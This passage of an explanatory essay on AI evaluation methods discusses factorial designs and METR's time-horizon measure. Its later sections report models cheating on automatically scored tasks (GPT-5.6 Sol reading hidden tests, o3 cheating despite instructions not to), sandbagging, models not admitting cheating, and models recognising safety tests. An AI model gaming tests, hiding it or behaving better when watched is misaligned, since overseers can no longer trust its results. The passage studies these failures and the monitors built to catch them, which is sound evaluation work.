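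These gaps mix the effect of the question format with the effect of the scoring method, because a program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The 19.6 points could come from the models, a lenient judge or both. Adding more questions scored the same way would not separate these explanations, but rescoring the stored answers might. Gringras suggests having people rescore the open-ended answers without seeing the judge's labels.

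In this experiment, open-ended questions got higher scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks where map-reduce did worst, so the open-ended format alone doesn't explain why map-reduce lowers scores. Map-reduce may lower them because a worker that isn't given the answer options can give a reasonable answer that fits none of them, and the final call still has to pick one.

A scaffold also adds its own instructions. To separate their effect from that of the number of calls, Gringras compared three scaffolds that all made four calls but told the model to check its answer more or less forcefully. With minimal instructions, BBQ scores stayed within 4 points of direct use for all six models. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, every model's score fell, by 2 to 22 points. Much of the drop came from questions where the passage gave the answer but the model now replied that it couldn't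 tell. An evaluator who had tested only the aggressive version could have wrongly attributed the drop to the extra calls.

### Running half of the combinations

A full factorial design includes every combination of the factors' levels. With two levels each, three factors have 8 combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024. A fractional factorial design saves money by running only a carefully chosen subset of these combinations.

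Suppose the evaluator in the invented example also wants to study answer format but can afford only four of the eight combinations. A standard half looks like this:

| Model | Scaffold | Format | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | Open-ended | 10% |
| A | Scaffolded | Multiple-choice | 30% |
| B | Plain | Multiple-choice | 20% |
| B | Scaffolded | Open-ended | 22% |

The design is balanced, because each format appears once with each model and once with each scaffold condition. The rates assume that format makes no difference, but the open-ended cells average 16% and the multiple-choice cells 25%, so format appears to make a 9-point difference. Those 9 points are half of the 18-point interaction between model and scaffold. In this design, the format effect and the interaction are aliased, meaning that no analysis can separate them, because both are calculated by comparing the same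 pairs of cells.

Aliasing does little harm if the interaction is small, but sometimes the interaction is the main result. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models about 30 cancer treatments. They varied whether the treatment was standard or alternative, whether the user favoured or doubted it, and whether the user's five messages formed one conversation or arrived separately. Neither the type of treatment nor the user's attitude mattered much on its own. Favourable messages got unsafe responses 12% of the time and doubtful ones 8%. The combination of the two factors mattered more. When the user's view went against the evidence, by favouring an alternative treatment or doubting a standard one, 14.4% of responses were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when it agreed.

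Kouzy and colleagues ran all eight combinations, so their data show what half of them would have suggested:

| | Separate messages | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User's view goes against the evidence | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| User's view agrees with the evidence | 8.2% | 2.2% |

One standard half would use separate messages for every view that goes against the evidence and a single conversation for every view that agrees with it. The evaluator would compare 21.2% with 2.2% and find a gap of 19 points. With the other half, the evaluator would compare 8.1% with 8.2% and find a gap of 0.1 points.

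Testing only a fraction of the combinations can lose less information when there are more factors. With five two-level factors, a well-chosen 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate every main effect and every two-factor interaction, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. An evaluator who doubts that assumption can often run the other 16 later.

Even a full design can end up with gaps. Kouzy and colleagues planned 1,680 conversations and excluded 408 in which a response failed or was cut short. Only 38 of the 120 conversations with DeepSeek R1 Distill remained. If longer answers were cut off more often and also differed in safety, the remaining conversations are a biased sample.

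### One wording, two or a sample

The simplest approach is to use the same prompt template for every model. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sent identical prompts to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku to test for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Identical prompts rule out the possibility that one model did better because it received easier wording. The results can show that one model beat another on these prompts, but another template could favour a different model, and an evaluator with a single template can't estimate how much the differences between models depend on the template.

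Srikantha and colleagues also report clear differences between open and closed models. Their only closed model was Claude Haiku, so the differences could come from something particular to that model rather than from its being closed. Claude Haiku also judged the answers, so any bias toward its own style would make its behaviour look better. Another judge could rescore the stored answers, but a general claim about open and closed models would require testing more closed models.

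Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, crossed two prompts with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. He wrote specifications for 100 web applications and froze them before generating anything. Each tool built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, for 400 applications in total. Security scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application with the added paragraph (95% interval for the reduction, 29% to 40%). Crossing the factors let him check whether the benefit depended on the tool, and it was about the same for both.

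The comparison between the prompts is fair, but the added paragraph changes several things at once. It includes instructions for secure password storage and login cookies, and the tools often responded by adding login systems to applications that had no users. The applications relied on roughly twice as many outside software packages, and warnings about serious flaws in those packages also increased. Andročec acknowledges that the paragraph changes the size of the application as well as its security. He can therefore describe the effect of this paragraph in these two tools, but he would need to test several differently worded paragraphs to make a claim about security instructions in general.

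To make claims about wording in general, an evaluator has to define a population of wordings and sample from it. The population could be messages that real users wrote to ask for the same thing, or rewordings that another model produces. Suppose the difference between two models' failure rates varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points. Using one wording adds a standard error of 6 points to the comparison, however many questions the evaluator asks. With ten randomly drawn wordings, the added standard error falls to 6/√10, or 1.9 points. The result applies to the average across that population, and future users may word their requests differently.

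### Dilemmas the models write themselves

In all of these studies, the models being compared received the same questions. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026), each model instead wrote its own. The prompt named two values, such as security and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature), along with a field such as medicine or defence, a severity and a deadline. The model then invented a dilemma to fit this description and chose one of the two values. In other parts of the study, the models chose between kinds of evidence or sources of information in the same way. Eight models gave 366,120 responses in total.

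Each of the eight models in Lee's study responded only to dilemmas it had written itself. GPT-5 Nano chose security in 97.0% of its dilemmas that involved security, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 77.7%. Lee attributes such differences to the models' priorities, but GPT-5 Nano may also have written dilemmas in which the threat to security was graver, and Claude Haiku 4.5 might have chosen security just as often in those. As in the invented example, the differences between models can't be separated from the differences between dilemmas.

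Lee had each model write its own dilemmas because those written by a researcher might make one option more sympathetic. Lee accepts, however, that models might write scenarios that justify the choices they already favour, and partly addresses this by having each model write five dilemmas for every set of conditions. All five choices agreed in 57% to 69% of these groups, depending on the model, compared with the 6% expected from coin tosses, so the choices do follow a pattern. But a model that always exaggerates threats to security would do so in all five dilemmas, and the agreement would be just as high.

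Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every group, and takes this to confirm that the models have "genuine, measurable preferences". But with only two options, at least three of five choices must always agree, so random choices would give the same result.

Lee lists as a limitation that the models were not compared on identical dilemmas, and proposes adding a set written in advance. All models would then answer the same questions, though the result could depend on who wrote them. It would reveal more to have each of the eight models choose in 500 dilemmas written by each of the eight. That would take 32,000 choices, less than a tenth of what Lee collected. Lee's organisation could do this without new dilemmas if it has kept the full texts, but outsiders can't because it doesn't release them. The current data do support a claim about how often each model chooses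 security when it also writes the question.

### What full crossing costs

Each new factor multiplies the number of combinations, but the evaluator can still test them all by dividing the same number of attempts among more cells. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has 4,000 attempts and puts 1,000 in each of the four cells. Each model still gets 2,000 attempts, so the comparison between models is about as precise as if the evaluator had ignored scaffolds, and the evaluator can also estimate the effect of the scaffold.

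The interaction's standard error is 2.5 points, twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many attempts as detecting a main effect of the same size. Large interactions take far fewer attempts to detect than small ones. With 200 attempts per cell on independent prompts, or 800 in total, the evaluator would detect the 18-point interaction about 90% of the time.

The same attempts can also be used to test more than one factor. Running all of Gringras's study with each of five wordings would have taken 314,040 attempts. He could instead have randomly assigned one of the five wordings to each question and used it for every model and scaffold. This would have required no extra attempts and given each wording about 520 questions. Comparisons between wordings would have been less precise, because each wording would have had different questions. But he could still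 have compared the models on the same questions within each wording, and seen whether their ranking changed between wordings.

The resources needed to test another prompt or scaffold vary widely. Srikantha and colleagues spent less than $2 on model calls for their whole study, so a second template would have cost about $2 more. Andročec's 400 applications took 27.8 hours of computer time, and a second security paragraph would have required 200 more applications. In Gringras's study, a map-reduce attempt used almost five model calls, compared with one for a direct attempt.

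The objection is much stronger when a single attempt takes hours or needs an expert to mark it, especially if the evaluator also wants to vary the effort budget. The evaluator can then choose which cells to leave out based on the decision the results will inform. If an official only needs to know which of two models is safer in one particular scaffold, testing both models in that scaffold is enough, and the evaluator can leave the plain condition for later.

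## METR's time-horizon task suite

METR, a non-profit research group, tests AI agents (models inside a scaffold) on tasks that take a skilled person from one second to more than 20 hours. Long tasks are expensive because someone has to write each one, check its scoring and pay experts to attempt it. METR therefore has far fewer tasks than a typical question benchmark has questions. It reports each agent's result as a time horizon, measured in hours of human work.

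METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

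### From passes and fails to hours

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, according to a METR reanalysis by Barry (March 2026), though METR's methods page describes six attempts.

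Each task has a human time t, which METR measures or estimates. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

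t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. This is about a tenth of the model's 50% horizon.

Because tasks in a family resemble each other, METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much.

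METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling its data, a method called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

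More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow that interval. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even if the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task in the mixed third, the variance from answer noise after eight attempts per task would be only about 6% of the variance between tasks.

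### Enough tasks for a trend

In a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explains why the original suite had only 170 tasks. The team mainly wanted to know how fast horizons were growing and when they would reach a month of work if the trend continued. Writing and timing tasks was expensive, so the team did only as much as it needed for a reasonably robust answer.

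Large errors in individual horizons can have little effect on a trend over several years. Suppose the best horizon grows from two seconds to one hour in six years. That is a factor of 1,800, or 10.8 doublings, so the horizon doubles every 6.7 months. If the true final horizon is half an hour, the doubling time becomes 7.3 months, and if it is two hours, 6.1 months. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time at all.

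A trend over one year is much more sensitive to measurement error. If the horizon doubles three times in a year, the doubling time is four months, but the same twofold error in the last horizon could change the estimate to three or six months.

METR's revision of the suite had a similar effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes how it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
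|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement since 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Individual models' horizons changed much more than the long trend did. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

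METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict criteria for including tasks. The revision therefore changed what was being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. METR says the process highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks.

METR switched evaluation software at the same time, which could have made the effects of the two changes hard to tell apart. To separate them, it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software. The time horizons were almost the same. For example, those for OpenAI's o3 were 116 and 119 minutes.

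Kwa says that the data are also insufficient for some secondary analyses and analyses of subsets. If the 31 long tasks were divided evenly between software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, an analyst estimating a separate horizon for each field would have only about ten long tasks per field, some of them probably from the same family.

### How long a task takes a person

To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete it as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would lengthen the recorded times by about 25%.

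METR has no usable human timing for many of its tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead, for instance because too few people succeeded. Measured times are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for the strongest models, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have one. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

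METR counts only successful attempts, which is a form of selection. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, although a typical person would need longer. Kwa defends the rule by arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The blogger ErnestScribbler found in a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

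ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, because that requires more data about the people who attempted each task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data. If stronger professionals did attempt the harder tasks, METR's times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR accepts that its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, and compares its professionals to new hires or freelancers. If this doubles the time for every task, it doubles every horizon but does not change the trend. A more serious problem for the trend, which Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with raising, is that most long tasks have only estimated times.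 If the experts consistently overestimate long tasks but not short ones, that error could account for part of the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Refitting the curve

In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and required no new attempts. Barry then used the stored results to test how much the horizons depended on other choices in the analysis.

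The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against that curve, so fitting produces a flatter curve that gives such failures a higher probability. For a model near the end of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results describe a strictly better model, but its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

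He also tried about ten other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some with no fixed shape. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives gave 50% horizons that were shorter than METR's but generally within its confidence interval.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the other families, and predicting the missing results. Leaving out the whole family kept closely related tasks out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best.

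Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve with a shape shared by 26 models, and it predicted held-out results better still. The fit, which needed only METR's stored data, shows that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

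No curve can make up for missing long tasks, however. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the predicted success rate at 30 hours is still 37%, and the suite has no tasks longer than that. METR has no data on the lengths at which such a model would nearly always fail, so the far end of the curve depends on its assumed shape. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, with intervals that often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

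### Five public research tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

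Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the ones in RE-Bench. The model also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so the suite can't separate the effect of a task being public from the effect of it being this kind of task. Adding a few private tasks of the same kind could make that possible.

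### Subtracting noise from the human times

Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Even if these errors are random, the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times are too high, so a model that completes a "20-hour" task may really have completed a 12-hour one. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

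Nobody knows the true lengths, so Barry used a technique called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more noise to see what effect it has and then works backwards:

1. Multiply the recorded times by random errors whose variance (on a logarithmic scale) is λ times that of the errors already present. At λ = 1, the total variance doubles. Create 200 such datasets for each value of λ.
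2. Fit the success curve to each dataset and find how the horizon grows with λ. Barry assumed that it equals the observed horizon times e^(cλ), and estimated c.
3. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the original noise.

Doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by about 56% on average, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.56. For Opus 4.6, this gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original.

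The third step is an extrapolation, because an analyst can add noise to data but can't remove it. Even the simulated effects varied widely, ranging from no change to a 150% increase across the middle 95% of datasets at about λ = 1. Barry had to estimate the size of the experts' errors from tasks that people had also completed, but 26 of the 31 long tasks have no measured times to check against. SIMEX corrects only random errors, so it would miss a tendency to overestimate every long task.

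Barry concludes that the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Timing people on more of the long tasks would reduce this uncertainty more reliably than another analysis. METR could still do that, since the tasks remain available even though some of the older models don't.

### Fourteen tasks from one to four hours

The blogger shash42 criticised the suite in 2025 for having only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Many of that year's leading models had horizons in this range, from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a new model always solves one task in this range that the last model always failed, the success rate in the range rises by 7 percentage points. Training data that happened to cover a few of the tasks' topics could therefore noticeably lengthen a model's horizon without a similar improvement in its general ability.

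METR fits the curve to the whole suite, so the horizon doesn't depend on those 14 tasks alone. But the other tasks help only to the extent that the curve has the right shape, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't between two and 30 minutes.

Kwa replies that METR never claimed much precision. For Opus 4.5, he quotes a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and adds "we mean those error bars". Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but he sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

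These replies are convincing for the long-run trend, which covers a range of horizons far wider than any of these errors. They concede the criticism for comparisons between one release and the next, which is how many people read the chart. METR's larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has since reduced the uncertainty somewhat. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times the estimate on the larger one.

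### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance, and points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. Some work is worth automating only if the system almost never fails. For h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number would mean very little because the curve has only two parameters, and results on hard tasks affect both. According to Kwa, a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

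To measure a 99% horizon, METR would have to observe how often models fail at each task length. By the rule of three, a model must succeed on about 300 tasks without a failure to show that its failure rate is at most about 1%. Kwa also estimates that each length band would need about 300 tasks. Covering one minute to about 17 hours with ten bands that double in length would take 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as METR has.

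The tasks would also have to be very diverse. Three hundred versions of the same database repair might never include the kind of problem that makes the model fail in actual use. Finally, the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass because of a scoring error, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

### Tasks that a program can score

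METR also selects for tasks that a program can score. Witkin, citing METR's own paper, points out that this makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for judgment. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes heavily, and none involve working with other people or agents. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result. Automatic scoring can also go wrong, and METR (June 2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

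Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart therefore greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The curve with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which describes a model from February, predicts about 70% for a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimates both the times and the success rates itself, and work that takes its researchers three hours could take METR's professionals much longer, since they don't know the project. But selecting tasks that are easy to score would produce a gap in this direction.

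Kwa accepts that the suite may be biased in this way and limits his claims to software and research tasks. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR could not have found that difference by refitting the curve to software tasks.

METR has since moved towards harder and less tidy tasks. METR (September 2026) used only five tasks, over ten working days, to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a broader update. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable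 Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful.

The longer tasks address the lack of data at the top of the range, but the times humans need to complete them are again estimates. The open-ended tasks can measure judgment that a program can't score, but METR now needs experts to assess the work, and they may disagree. If two or more experts scored the same work independently, their scores would show how much of the variation comes from the scoring.

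## GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three results

When a program scores the attempts, a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the program instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR ran Time Horizon 1.1 on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three ways of counting those attempts:

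| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |
| Nothing, because METR drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model is not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

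The counting rule mattered much less for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor is at least 24. More frequent cheating explains part of the increase. The rest probably comes from the shortage of long tasks, because rescoring attempts at a few of them can greatly shift the far end of the curve.

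### What each rule measures

When cheating counts as failure, the success rate estimates how often the model completes a task within the rules when it is free to break them. This is the relevant number for a company that would throw away a cheated result. It can understate the model's ability, since the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

If cheating counts as success, the result estimates how often the model gets a passing score by any means. That rate partly reflects the model's skill at finding loopholes in a test, which may be of little use in work that has no hidden answer.

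Dropping the attempts estimates the success rate among those in which the model didn't cheat. This would show what the model could do if cheating were impossible, but only if cheating had nothing to do with whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at short tasks and 100 at long ones, and every cheating attempt gets a passing score:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
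|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 85 | 20 |
| Honest failures | 10 | 20 |
| Cheating attempts | 5 | 60 |
| Success rate, cheating as failure | 85% | 20% |
| Success rate, cheating as success | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate, cheating dropped | 89% | 50% |

Dropping the cheating attempts hardly changes the success rate on short tasks but raises it from 20% to 50% on long ones. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, perhaps only 6 of the 60 cheating attempts would have succeeded without cheating. The model's true success rate on the long tasks would then be 26%, but an evaluator who dropped the attempts would place the 50% horizon at the length of these tasks.

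The other two rules give limits for the honest success rate on the long tasks. It would be 20% if none of the 60 attempts could have succeeded honestly and 80% if all of them could. Similarly, 11.3 hours and 270 hours are rough limits for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, provided that METR detected nearly all the cheating. They are only rough because turning failures on short tasks into successes can shorten the fitted horizon, as Barry's reanalysis showed.

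Dropping the attempts that involved cheating also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A task loses all its data only if the model cheats in all eight attempts. The chance of that is 2% if the model cheats in 60% of its attempts at the task, and 66% if it cheats in 95% of them. Cheating can be concentrated this heavily in particular tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts across one large set of tasks but in every attempt at one research task. Without data on the missing long tasks, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

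Running more attempts at those tasks would mostly produce more cheating. Telling the model not to cheat may not help much either. METR tried several such instructions with o3 on one task, with 20 attempts per instruction, and the model still planned to cheat in most of them. A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, if the evaluator still has access to the model.

### From transcripts to labels

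METR could compare the three rules because it had transcripts of the attempts, access to the model's raw reasoning text, and a label on each attempt it judged to be cheating. METR could have calculated only the figure of more than 270 hours from pass-or-fail scores alone. Such a high number might have made it suspicious, but it couldn't have known which passes to remove. The labels also have to include cheating attempts that failed, because the first two rules count them as failures and the third drops them.

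In its 2025 work on o3, METR looked for cheating by checking for impossibly high scores on tasks where the score has no fixed maximum. This doesn't work for tasks scored only as pass or fail, so METR had a second language model, called a monitor, read the transcripts from those tasks and flag suspicious ones for people to review.

METR tried both methods on the same attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score check found three real cases, and the monitor found four, including two of those three. If the methods work independently, the monitor caught roughly two thirds of all cases, so there were about six in total and both methods missed about one. The true number may well be higher, because both methods probably find blatant cheating more easily than subtle cheating.

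To test monitors on more data, METR (2025) assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts with labels for cheating and other behaviour that can spoil an evaluation. On the 2,690 transcripts that people reviewed, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the problem attempts while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how common cheating is. If 0.7% of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, a monitor that catches 85% of cases finds about six of the seven but also flags 50 honest attempts, so people have to read about nine transcripts for each case they confirm. If 12.6% involve cheating, about seven in ten flags are correct, but the monitor misses 19 cases. Any missed case that passed a long task would still lengthen the measured horizon.

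The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often, in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. The gap between the two OpenAI models is smaller than its standard error. METR's different ranking need not conflict with AISI's, because METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

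On MALT, reasoning text made little difference to detecting cheating, which usually leaves traces in the model's code, but was essential for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Nearly all the sandbagging examples, though, came from a model that METR had instructed to sandbag. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore need to record the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

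Outside testers can get raw reasoning text only if the developer provides it. OpenAI gave METR access under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that models recognise

An evaluator can often see from the transcript that a model copied an answer. But if a model recognises a safety test and behaves better than usual, the transcript may show only good behaviour. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use.

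In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published tests for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't want. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gave these and other tests to GPT-5.2 and compared the results with real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitors also checked the original reasoning for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight.

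| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked, but not whether it made the same judgement during the test. The second column misses any recognition the model didn't put into words. GPT-5.2 may therefore have recognised anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the scheming tests while taking them.

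*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues also found that the model used in a real transcript is a confounding factor. Models mistook real coding sessions for tests 41% of the time when the sessions were with Claude Opus, 53% with GPT models and 60% with Gemini. Changing the mix of models in the real transcripts therefore changes the measured awareness and can change the ranking of the models under test. Evaluators can correct for this only if they have a record of which model wrote each transcript.

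Counting how often models mention a test is an unreliable way to measure how often they recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found a signal in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 honesty-test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. This weak link is less surprising given that all 1,000 prompts were tests and a model may have recognised most of them.

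These findings make a recent result for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that the model was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. OpenAI cautions in its system card that the model might recognise fewer tests, or might recognise them without saying so. Counting these statements across more tests would not show which explanation is correct.

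### Why more recognisable tests don't help

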